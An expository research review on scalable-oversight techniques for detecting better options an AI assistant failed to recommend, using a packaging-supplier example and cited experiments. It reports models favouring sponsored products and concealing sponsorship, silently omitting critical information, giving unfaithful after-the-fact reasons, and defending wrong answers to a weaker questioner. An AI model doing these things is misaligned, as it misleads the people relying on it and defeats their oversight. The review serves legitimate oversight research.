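# Oversight techniques for surfacing better options an AI assistant passed over

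## Forgone value and what counts as evidence of it

When an AI assistant recommends a product, a plan or a course of action, the user can often tell whether the recommendation is acceptable. It is much harder to tell whether it was the best one available, since that depends on options the assistant may never have mentioned. AI safety researchers treat this as part of scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when the human judges have limited skills and time. Experiments in the field have mostly tested whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. But a recommendation can contain no incorrect statements and still leave the person who follows it worse off than another option would have. For such cases, researchers have proposed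 ranked lists of alternatives, a second model that objects to the choice, debates between two models, and independent searches for something better.

In a hypothetical case, the purchasing manager of a manufacturing firm asks an AI assistant to find a cheaper packaging supplier. The assistant recommends Supplier A, which would save the firm $100,000 a year, and attaches a correct quotation and good references. It does not mention Supplier B, which meets the same specification and would save $140,000 a year. The manager checks the quotation, finds it in order and signs. The firm saves $40,000 a year less than it could have, and its accounts do not show the difference.

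The firm, or the manager who decides for it, is the principal: the person or body on whose behalf the assistant acts and who decides whether to accept its recommendation. A weak principal is one who knows less, or can work out less, about the task than the assistant does. Weakness in this sense is relative to the task. The manager may know more about cardboard than any language model and still be a weak principal here, because the assistant can read four hundred price lists in an afternoon and the manager cannot. Supplier B is a passed-over option, meaning one that was available and better for the principal than the assistant's recommendation, but that the assistant did not recommend. What the principal loses is the forgone value:

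forgone value = U(best available option) − U(recommended option)

U stands for value to the principal, so in the example the forgone value is $140,000 − $100,000 = $40,000 a year. Forgone value can't be negative, because the recommended option is one of the available options. A technique can be useful without finding the best option. For example, finding a supplier that saves $120,000 would recover half the loss. U is the value expected at the time of the decision, so if Supplier B went bankrupt two years later, that would not by itself show that the assistant was right to leave it out. The cost of searching also matters, since a firm that spends $50,000 of staff time a year to recover $40,000 loses money.

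Buhl and colleagues use a closely related quantity to decide how much an occasional bad decision matters. They write ρ for a bound on the utility difference that any single decision can make, and k for the delay before developers retrain the system. They count a deployment as low-stakes when ρ × k is small relative to the total value at stake. By this measure, one bad supplier contract is low-stakes for a large firm, but if the assistant passes over $40,000 in each of 500 contracts before anyone corrects it, the forgone value is $20 million.

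The definition presupposes that the principal has values against which to score the options. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that this is not true of some decisions. A student who asks an assistant which career to prepare for is still working out what to care about, and living with the choice may change the answer, so no settled U exists when the advice arrives. Ji adds that this can happen even when options are abundant, so a longer list would not solve the problem. Forgone value is a measure for decisions whose criteria the principal could state at least roughly beforehand, such as choosing a packaging supplier or an apartment. Lo (2026) found such losses in a New York apartment audit, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, where 39.0% of the models' recommendations were worse on rent and commuting time than another listing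 the model had been shown that had at least as many bedrooms.

Nothing in the ordinary course of business corrects such losses. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, points out that a reader can check a false statement against a source but has nothing to look up when a statement is missing. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) adds that users who fail to notice an error also cannot flag it for further training. A satisfied manager's approval may therefore teach the next version of the assistant that Supplier A was a good answer.

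### Why the better option is missing

The assistant may leave Supplier B out of its answer because it never generated it as an option, because it generated it but ranked it below Supplier A, or because it recognised Supplier B as the better choice for the firm and withheld it. The manager sees the same answer in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

If an assistant searched a directory that doesn't list Supplier B, pressing it for more suggestions won't produce that name. Asking again helps only if the option has some chance of turning up. If each independent attempt produces Supplier B with probability 5%, twenty attempts miss it 36% of the time and sixty attempts miss it about 5% of the time. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls the zero-probability case a blind spot and shows that it sets a ceiling that neither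 more sampling nor better selection can raise. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports that 57% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems, still had no correct program after 500 attempts. The models in that work ran under memory constraints, and stronger ones would presumably leave fewer tasks unsolved, but whatever remains calls for a different source, such as another model, another database or a person who knows the trade.

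Misranking is a separate failure, measured by the generation-verification gap. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines this gap as the share of tasks on which at least one of K sampled answers is correct, minus the share on which the selection procedure picks a correct one. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), 16 samples included a correct answer for 68.93% of the problems in a hard test set, but the selection rule chose a correct one for only 37.99%. The gap grew from 22.45 percentage points with eight samples to 30.94 with sixteen. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) offers a mechanism for this pattern. Coverage, the chance that the pool contains a correct answer, keeps rising with every sample, but the accuracy of a vote among the samples levels off because the model's most common answer to some problems is wrong and further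 votes only confirm it.

An assistant can also misrank options because it knows too little about the principal. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a simulated shopping assistant whose questions favour an attribute on which a sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully and the recommender follows the answers faithfully, but the product can still be inferior according to preferences the assistant never asked about. The purchasing manager would be in that position if the assistant had asked about delivery times, on which Supplier A does well, and never about price. The assistant would then have to ask another question to rank Supplier B first, because more computation on the same answers would not change the ranking.

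An assistant withholds a better option when it has that option and can tell that it is better by the principal's own criteria, but leaves it out of the answer because of some other consideration. Sponsorship is the plainest example. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant's instructions mention a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. The model then sees two flights to Mumbai on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200–1,500 and another at $500–700. Ten open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. Both prices were in the prompt, so the models did not fail to find the cheaper flight, and they probably did not fail to recognize that it was cheaper.

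The consideration behind an omission need not be commercial, or even hostile to the user. Cahyono put 100 everyday questions to five models and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. With neutral memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out an item critical to the decision in 16% of answers. When its memory included the note "prefers short, simple answers", it did so in 64%. The rate also rose for the other four models, but by less, and between 78% and 96% of the answers with such a gap gave no sign of it. The cause is unusually clear because the facts and the question stayed fixed. If a model gives a warning under one memory and drops it under another, it was able to produce the warning. Cahyono's items were mostly warnings and considerations rather than rival options, so the percentages do not carry over to suppliers, though the same stored preference could just as easily shorten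 a list of suppliers. The UK AI Security Institute gives a more worrying example, in which each piece of an assistant's advice on experiments is sound, but the assistant systematically withholds what the researchers have overlooked.

A principal may want to work out from the recommendations alone why an assistant passed over an option. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies a version of this problem in the economic theory of choice. In its model, the assistant receives a menu S and forms an interpretation of it, I(S), then recommends whatever it prefers most within I(S). The user cannot observe I(S), which may omit items on the menu or include items that are not on it. If the menu holds Suppliers A and B and the assistant recommends A, it may prefer A to B, or B may be missing from I(S), in which case the assistant did not compare the two.

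The principal can settle the matter with one more question, by offering a menu that contains only Supplier B. If the assistant recommends B, then B belongs to its interpretation of that menu. Kops and Tsakas assume that interpretations are monotonic, meaning that anything the assistant considers on a smaller menu it also considers on every larger menu that contains it. Under this assumption, the assistant also considered B the first time and ranked A higher.

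The inference has two weaknesses in practice. It requires the principal to put Supplier B on a menu, so the principal must already know about Supplier B. Its assumption also fails for an assistant that loses track of items only when the list gets long. Even where the assumption holds, the recommendations generally fit more than one preference ranking, so every recommendation may match the principal's wishes while the assistant's underlying ranking does not. The model also can't distinguish an assistant that withholds Supplier B for a sponsor's sake from one that prefers A.

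### Showing that a better option exists, and showing that none does

One example is enough to show that something better than Supplier A exists. Whoever finds Supplier B can give its quotation to the manager, who can call the supplier to confirm the price and specification. The manager then knows that the assistant passed over a better option, without having to understand how the finder searched or trust the finder. Checkable evidence is evidence that the principal can verify with their own means, such as a price, a test result, or a counterexample.

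An assistant that presents Supplier A with three worse candidates has shown only that A beats those three. To show that no better option exists, it would have to rule out every other supplier. Adding more inferior candidates, however many, is not enough, because Supplier B may be better and not yet checked.

This problem can be avoided in favourable conditions. If the list of options is complete, a human or automated reviewer can check every one. Without a list, an upper bound on the value of any option can limit how much was forgone. For example, if the cost of raw materials prevents any supplier from saving the firm more than $105,000, a manager who chooses Supplier A, which saves $100,000, forgoes at most $5,000. Open markets and research plans seldom provide a complete list or a useful bound.

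The asymmetry also matters for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) contrasts two standards of proof. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues (2018), a debater's inability to refute an argument could count as reliable proof of the other side's position. In the worst case, judges may have to retreat to a stricter standard and decide only when one side has supplied positive proof, which gives up some of the proposal's power. Under the strict standard, a debater can establish that Supplier B is better than Supplier A, but no one can establish that A is the best unless a list or a bound is available. The looser standard allows that conclusion, but it depends on assuming that the opponent would have found Supplier B and said so.

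So a failed search can count for something, and how much it counts depends on how good the search was.

### A test for surfacing

To recover forgone value, a technique has to bring a passed-over option to the principal's notice (surfacing) and help the principal judge which of two options in view is better (comparison). A technique may be strong at one step and useless at the other, and experiments that report only the final decision don't show which step it was strong at.

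An assistant can easily surface a better option if there is no limit on how many it lists. If it lists every packaging firm in the country, it will include Supplier B, but four hundred names would leave the manager about where the search began. Similarly, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that a system that selects candidates for review can achieve perfect coverage without any labelled data by flagging everything. A coverage target is meaningful only alongside a restriction, such as a limit on how much the reviewers have to read.

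A technique's output is evidence of a better option only if the output would have been different had no better option existed. If the assistant would have written the same paragraph either way, the principal can't learn from it whether a better option exists, however sensible it reads.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a given report if a better option exists, divided by the probability of the same report if none does. Bayes' rule then gives the updated odds:

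odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a better option exists for 300 of 1,000 recommendations like the manager's. The prior probability that a better option exists is then 30%.

Now suppose the assistant must always show one alternative. An alternative then appears in all 300 cases with a better option and in all 700 without. The likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing one leaves the probability of a better option at 30%. The content of the alternative may still be informative, but only to a principal who can assess it, and that assessment belongs to the comparison step.

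Suppose instead that a separate search produces checkable evidence of a better option in 60% of the cases where one exists and in 5% of the cases where none does. The false positives might be genuine quotations that leave out freight. The evidence then appears in 180 of the 300 cases with a better option and in 35 of the 700 without one, so seeing it raises the probability that a better option exists from 30% to 180/215, or about 84%. The likelihood ratio is 60/5 = 12.

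The search finds nothing in 120 cases with a better option and 665 without one. An empty result therefore lowers the probability that the assistant passed over a better option to 120/785, or about 15%, with a likelihood ratio of 40/95, or 0.42. This gives the manager some evidence that no better option exists, but not assurance. If the search caught 95% of better options at the same false-alarm rate, those counts would be 15 and 665, and an empty result would lower the probability to about 2%.

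Checkability matters here because it limits false alarms. A fluent critic might make a plausible case for switching in 60% of the cases that have a better option and, because the manager cannot verify its claims, in 30% of the cases that don't. If 30% of all cases have a better option, an objection from this critic raises the probability of one only to 180/390, or 46%. If the critic objected equally often in both kinds of case, the probability would stay at 30%, however persuasive the objection.

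The test can be applied to one of Cahyono's experiments, in which the models had a standing instruction never to drop decision-critical information when simplifying, and to say so in one line if they had left details out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answers with an undisclosed gap fell from 54% to 5%, but answers with any gap fell only from 68% to 58%. The instruction mostly added notices rather than restoring the missing content. Whether a notice is informative depends on how often complete answers carry the same line. If nearly every answer ends with "some details omitted", readers will reasonably learn to skip it.

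### When a forced alternative helps

A manager who sees both suppliers still has to choose between them and could mistakenly pick either one. The same illustrative figures show how such mistakes affect the rule that an assistant must always present an alternative.

A better option exists in 30% of cases. Let the alternative on show be such an option in 60% of those, which is 18% of all cases, and let adopting it gain the firm $40,000 a year. In the other 82% the alternative is worse than the recommendation. It might be a Supplier C that saves $80,000, so that a switch from Supplier A loses $20,000. The manager adopts whichever option looks better and judges correctly with probability p, whichever way the truth lies. Compared with simply accepting the recommendation, the average gain per decision is

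0.18 × p × $40,000 − 0.82 × (1 − p) × $20,000 = $7,200p − $16,400(1 − p)

| Correct comparisons (p) | Gain from right switches | Loss from wrong switches | Net per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4,320 | $6,560 | −$2,240 |
| 70% | $5,040 | $4,920 | +$120 |
| 90% | $6,480 | $1,640 | +$4,840 |

The manager's break-even accuracy is 16,400/23,600, or about 69.5%. Below that, the firm would be better off if the manager never saw a second supplier. The threshold is this high because most forced alternatives are worse than the recommendation, so chances to make a wrong switch outnumber chances to make a right one by more than four to one. At 70% accuracy, the manager would switch in 372 of 1,000 decisions, and 246 of those switches would be mistakes. The rule still comes out $120 ahead because a right switch gains twice what a wrong one loses.

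These results depend on the inputs. If the first recommendation is stronger, good alternatives are rarer and the principal needs to be more accurate. The formula also does not account for a manager who knows their own judgement is poor and so switches only when the difference looks large.

Real judges vary in where they fall on this scale, and the way an assistant describes the options can move them. The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) randomly designated one in five displayed products as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored product 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search interface, 26.8% when a chatbot only placed those products first, and 61.2% when the chatbot actively promoted them, although the alternatives were still displayed. This shows that promoting one option can lead people to pass over others they can see. The experiment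 does not give a value for p, because it measured which products people picked and not what they lost by picking them.

Measurements are cleaner in software, because hidden tests show afterwards which candidate was right. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the small model GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. A selector built from model critics and pairwise comparisons, without access to the hidden tests, reached 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible improvement over a single attempt. This suggests that candidates can be compared well without an answer key, at least where a reviewer can read the code.

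A second experiment by the same group isolates the comparison step. They held a pool of candidate patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, fixed and gave the selector more information about the software repository. Its edge over chance in pairwise comparisons rose from 0.04 to 0.09 (roughly 54% to 59% correct), and the share of the possible improvement it recovered rose from 24% to 40%. Since the candidates were the same, the gain came from better selection. The group also found that a misaligned comparator can make performance worse than using no comparator, which matches the negative row of the table in another setting.

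A comparison can fail because there is too little evidence or because the evidence is used poorly. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* measures both kinds of failure for programs that a model checks with tests it wrote itself. CodeT, a rule for picking programs by their test results, lost between 4.3 and 7.7 percentage points because it did not use all the information in the results. Between 5.4 and 18.6 points were out of reach of any rule because right and wrong programs often behaved identically on the tests. Similarly, a manager comparing two quotations that both omit the freight charge cannot work out which is cheaper overall by studying them more closely.

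Taking a majority vote over repeated comparisons can make a weak comparator more reliable. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if a comparator picks the better candidate with probability ½ + σ, for any σ above zero, the error of a majority over r independent votes shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2rσ²). If three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, which would raise the manager's average gain from $120 to about $2,100. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 64.8% of the time, and the manager would still lose money on average. The proof requires votes that are independent given the candidates, but three readings by the same person, or by copies of the same model, may repeat the same mistake.

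All these software results concern patches that either work or fail. Suppliers A and B both work and differ by degree on several criteria, so we can infer little about purchasing from the percentages. The separation of surfacing from comparison and the arithmetic still apply.

A weak principal can also use that arithmetic to rely less on their own comparisons. Suppose the manager adopts every alternative that comes with checkable evidence and ignores the rest. Out of 1,000 decisions, the manager makes 180 switches that gain $40,000 each and 35 that lose, say, $20,000 each, for an average gain of $6,500 per decision. This is more than the manager would earn by judging forced alternatives at 90% accuracy, and the only skill it requires is confirming a quotation.

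## Ranked alternatives written by the same model

The cheapest way to get a second option is to ask the assistant for one. Instead of accepting Supplier A, the purchasing manager can ask for a ranked list, in four parts:

1. Several suppliers that meet the specification. This is the part that can surface Supplier B.
2. A ranking by the manager's criteria, which the manager can dispute.
3. The trade-offs of each supplier, for example $20,000 more in savings for two weeks' longer delivery.
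4. The reason each of the others did not come first. "Supplier B cannot handle the volume" is a claim that one phone call can refute.

The model that wrote the original recommendation also writes all four alternatives, with the same price lists, the same training and the same sponsor, if any. How useful the list is depends on how far the alternatives can differ from the first answer.

### Repetition, and ways of asking

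The manager can ask for five suppliers in one answer, or open five new conversations and ask for one supplier in each. When the model writes a single list, it can take account of the suppliers it has already named, but in separate conversations it can't see its other answers and may name Supplier A five times.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of this repetition to the people who rate answers during training and who prefer familiar text even when it is no better. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings, in which both answers to a question had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to score an answer as more helpful if a base model, one without this kind of training, found it more probable. Apart from a noise term, the reward for answer y to question x is then

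r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar answers, estimated at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. β is the strength of the training penalty for departing from the base model. Among equally useful answers, the trained model's probabilities become proportional to π_ref^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. When α is above zero, γ is above 1, so training shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

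Suppose Suppliers A and B are equally good, and the base model would name A 80% of the time and B 20%. With γ = 2, the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, so the trained model names A 94% of the time. The chance of B appearing at least once in five fresh conversations falls from 67% to 26%. If B is better, r_true counteracts this shift, but only as far as the raters can recognise a better answer.

*PRISM* (2026) describes repeated samples that follow the same paths, which makes rare but stronger outputs harder to find. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a measurement by Liu in which, after alignment training, the sampled answers to a question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. A factual question may have only one right answer, but in a search for suppliers the same behaviour would make later samples repeat the first.

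Verbalized sampling rewords the prompt and is meant to counter this. The user asks for, say, five answers with a probability for each, and can restrict the request to answers the model considers less than 10% likely. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. But variety is valuable in itself in jokes and stories, so the gain may not carry over to purchasing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers in one list. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The smaller Llama 8B reached 92.4% and 89.3%.

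The number of answers made a larger difference than the wording of the request. With the plain request, GPT-4o covered 48.2% with ten answers and 89.8% with fifty, but only 94.1% with a thousand. A manager looking for an unusual supplier should probably ask for fifty names and filter them by price, because five would leave out most of the market. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues noticed that quality falls when a model writes too many candidates in one answer.

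The manager can also say how the options must differ, by asking for one local supplier, one overseas supplier, and one that is much cheaper but misses the delivery requirement. This guards against getting five versions of Supplier A, provided the manager picks a difference that matters.

### What the list can reveal about an omission

If the assistant never generated Supplier B, a longer list helps only if B has some chance of appearing, and the same is true of repeated attempts. If B isn't on the list, the manager can't tell whether it had a chance of appearing.

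A ranked list is most useful when the model has found a better option but ranked it too low. For example, if the model lists Supplier B third and includes its price, a manager who cares mainly about price can compare the entries and move Supplier B to first without a new search.

A ranked list is less likely to help when the model is withholding an option, because whatever kept Supplier B out of the answer can also keep it out of the list, or put it fourth with a discouraging remark about reliability. It is somewhat better to ask directly, "Do you know of any supplier that meets the specification and costs less than A?" Leaving B off a list of five contradicts nothing, whereas a false "no" is a misstatement that B's quotation would expose, though only if someone finds B.

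The sponsored-flight experiment described earlier shows how well a list can work when the assistant cannot withhold options. Maier and colleagues added one sentence to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-weight models. Both flights were already in the prompt, so the assistant did not have to surface any new options. The stated criterion may account for most of the effect, since asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered the rate to 2.4%.

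### Unverifiable advice from an interested adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard economic account of such advice. In its model, an adviser knows something the listener does not, messages are free, and the listener cannot check them. Each side understands the other's interests.

In a simple version of their model, the right amount for the firm to spend on packaging is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000 a year, and only the assistant knows the figure. The assistant wants the firm to spend b more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between actual spending and its ideal. If b is zero, the assistant can report the exact figure and the manager can believe it.

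With b = $10,000, an exact report is no longer credible, because the assistant would gain by inflating it. The assistant can still credibly report whether the figure is below or above $30,000. The manager spends $15,000 if told "below" and $65,000 if told "above". When the right figure is exactly $30,000, the assistant's ideal is $40,000, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers the lower spending when the figure is below $30,000 and the higher spending when it is above, so it has no reason to misreport. With b = $5,000, the most informative credible report has three bands. When b is $25,000 or more, there is only one band, so the manager learns nothing from the report.

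A longer list does not loosen this limit, because the adviser could already say as much as it wanted. The reason for rejecting Supplier B is another message from the same source, which can send it whether or not it is true. The limit applies only to claims the manager cannot check, so it does not cover prices the manager can confirm. Language models also don't calculate an equilibrium, and a manager may not know that a sponsor exists. This makes the outcome worse, because a manager who doesn't know about the sponsor takes the inflated figure at face value.

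A listener who knows about the bias can try to word their questions to counteract it. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) considers a shopper who wants affordable headphones from a site that earns more on expensive ones. The shopper can reword the query so that the site's biased interpretation matches what they wanted. The site may then try to infer the original intent, and each side ends up reasoning about the other's strategy.

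### Padding and irrelevant trade-offs

An assistant can make its preferred option look good by listing it with weak alternatives. Suppose Supplier C saves less than Supplier A, delivers later and has no offsetting advantage. C is then a dominated option, meaning that another available option is better on at least one stated criterion and at least as good on all the others. The manager can rule out dominated options without weighing one criterion against another. If only Supplier A remains, the list offered no real choice.

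There seems to be no published measurement of how often assistants pad lists this way. The nearest evidence comes from a second experiment by Maier and colleagues, in which the user asked to book the cheaper, unsponsored flight. The ten open-weight models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and in about half of those cases they described it more favourably than the flight the user had asked for. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified 72% of these replies as not making the sponsorship clear, although another judge model found far less concealment in the same replies.

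A weak option may also be hard to recognise. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), evaluators generally preferred the ways out of a dilemma that models wrote to those that people wrote. GPT-5's were the most popular overall but did worse on feasibility than those from two other models. A supplier list could include an arrangement that reads well but that no supplier would sign.

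The trade-offs in a ranked list can be accurate but irrelevant to the decision. If the list compares suppliers only on criteria that suit a sponsor, it can have the same slant as the questions in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. A manager can prevent some of this by naming the criteria in the request, but naming them all is harder because people often don't know what they would trade until they see the options.

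*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around that difficulty. In its example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept 3.3 if meals averaged under $30. A planner that follows the request literally will never consider those cheaper restaurants. Each test case starts from an existing planning benchmark. A program adds attributes where needed, such as a flight's on-time rate, and finds a trade-off that the available options offer. It then creates a simulated user who would accept the trade-off but has not mentioned it. The case stays in the test only if the trade-off leads to a plan clearly better, by the user's hidden scores, than any the request allows, and if cruder changes, such as raising the budget, fit the user's preferences less well.

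The researchers also wrote decoys to check these trade-offs against human judgement. A decoy gives up the same attribute as the genuine trade-off but offers in return something the traveller does not care about. Twenty students each judged three cases with a genuine trade-off and three with a decoy, choosing on behalf of a described traveller. They chose the plan outside the original request in 42 of 60 genuine cases and 11 of 60 decoy cases.

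So people can often tell a relevant compensating advantage from an irrelevant one, at least when they know what matters. The profile listed the decoy's attribute as unimportant, unlike real lists, and in one case five of ten participants still chose the decoy. The decoys were also experimental controls, so the study does not measure how people respond to filler planted by an assistant. If the manager in the earlier supplier example switched at the same rates, a forced alternative would gain the firm about $2,000 per decision, because the manager would make 70% of the right switches and only 18% of the wrong ones.

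The same study gives some support to asking for options that differ on a named dimension. It compared an assistant that only asked a simulated user about preferences with one that showed the user plans that broke a stated condition. Each had a budget of ten questions or displayed plans. Asking recovered 9.6% of the acceptable plans, weighted by how clearly acceptable they were, and showing plans recovered 43.6%. A fixed planner then produced an acceptable plan in 22% of cases after asking and 35% after showing plans, compared with 12% when given the original request and 55% when the user's actual trade-off was written in. The same model in ordinary agent software, free to mix its methods, also reached 31 to 36%, so showing more options did not always lead to a better final plan. The simulated user judged every plan exactly, which a weak principal cannot do.

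### Reasons written after the choice

The fourth part of the list, the reason for each rejection, is the easiest to overrate. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which a model's step-by-step reasoning left out factors that had biased its answer.

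In one business trial in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a chief executive's bonus depended on an operating income of $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. In its reasoning trace, which the recipient did not see, the model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, enough to reach the target. The trial also produced an ordinary business case, which argued that the $525,000 already invested was a sunk cost and that proven products would give a better return in the near term. A reader who had only the business case could not tell how much the bonus had influenced the recommendation. Some models mentioned the bonus openly and treated it as a legitimate business reason, and *Loyalty Capture* does not claim that the models recognised a conflict of interest and hid it.

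Changing an input and asking again gives better evidence of what drives a recommendation. Maier and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the flight experiment. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. The manager could replace the suppliers' names with letters and ask for the ranking again. If the ranking is stable when nothing changes but differs without the names, then the names affected it, whatever reasons the model gave. If the ranking stays the same, the manager has ruled out only the influence of names, and only among the suppliers on the list.

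### Questioning the model as an interactive proof

Even an unfaithful reason may contain claims that the manager can check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc build on this by treating a conversation with a single model as an interactive proof, a computer science idea in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The verifier only needs to ask questions that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, even if it doesn't understand how the prover reached its answer.

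The running example is a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes out all the requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with fixed records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random check exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies.

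People also make mistakes while checking. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes an actual check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q̄, and a single failure rejects the claim. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable probability of ever accepting a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that this probability stays within δ even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. The organiser can also ask follow-up questions prompted by suspicion, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check.

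The guarantee can require many checks. For 100 requirements, δ = 5% and a person who is right 90% of the time, the review needs more than 300 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 and would miss a lone conflict about 1% of the time, if the person's mistakes were independent. Each additional check also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to catch an error. A randomised test of a matrix multiplication catches a wrong result at least half the time, and in the paper's worked example five such tests were enough to keep false acceptance below 5%. That example's figures for human reliability are assumptions.

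In the experiments, which had no human participants, a weaker model questioned a stronger one about its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The weaker model chose its own questions instead of following the random-check procedure. In the table, "accepted" means that the weaker model accepted the first answer unchanged, and the likelihood ratio compares its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

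| Questions | Answering model / questioning model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |

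Haiku's acceptance was informative on the easier questions but close to worthless on the harder ones, where it may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the right steps. Questioning by a weak principal may therefore work well only on easier subjects, although the principal needs it most on harder ones. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was given the correct answer and instructed to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs, and in 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model.

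The purchasing manager can use the method to check "Supplier A meets the specification at the quoted price", because that claim breaks down into items that the manager can check against documents. The method does not work for "No supplier is better than A", because checking that claim still requires a complete list of suppliers, and the guarantees do not cover questions about what the manager prefers. If the assistant wrote the list, random draws from it can test only the suppliers that the assistant chose to include.

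## How people and weaker models use a list of alternatives

The manager may not choose Supplier B even when a list includes it. Several experiments have measured what decision makers do when they see more than one option. Their participants included data analysts, doctors and language models. Few of these experiments used a list of rival recommendations from an AI assistant, so some match the manager's situation more closely than others.

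### When every option is defensible

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) begins with a teacher who asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets will cost for a school group. The agent finds a correct price but assumes that all the children live in the state, and the teacher learns only on arrival that non-residents pay a surcharge. The teacher had not mentioned where the children lived because they did not know it mattered. If the agent had also shown the price for non-residents, the teacher could have spotted the problem at once.

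To test this idea, the researchers recruited 48 novice analysts and gave them two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about what decides fights among capuchin monkeys. For each question, nine reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results that ran from negative to positive. Participants stated a belief, read the results and then stated their belief again. On one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or the highest result. On the other they saw three analyses or all nine. The main measure was how far a displayed result moved them:

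weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Participants who saw several analyses gave the extreme result 0.28 less weight, a standardised effect of −0.63 (interval −0.99 to −0.24). Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine results, with an effect of −0.38 and an interval that just reaches zero. But they spent about 138 seconds longer on the results and, on nine-point scales, rated the material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding.

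The study's design explains part of this effect. Every display of several analyses included the median result, but people shown a single analysis never saw the median one. A single typical analysis might have left people just as close to the middle.

Participants gained little from seeing nine analyses rather than three. The estimates still favoured nine (−0.20 for weight and −0.24 for distance from the median), but both intervals extended well past zero. Participants who saw nine also reported putting slightly less mental effort into learning. Three alternatives may therefore be enough for this purpose, although a list meant to find an unusual supplier needs to be much longer.

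The study also found that people seldom think of alternatives themselves. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model that the analysis had not used. Ten more wanted to change the variables or the model but did not say how.

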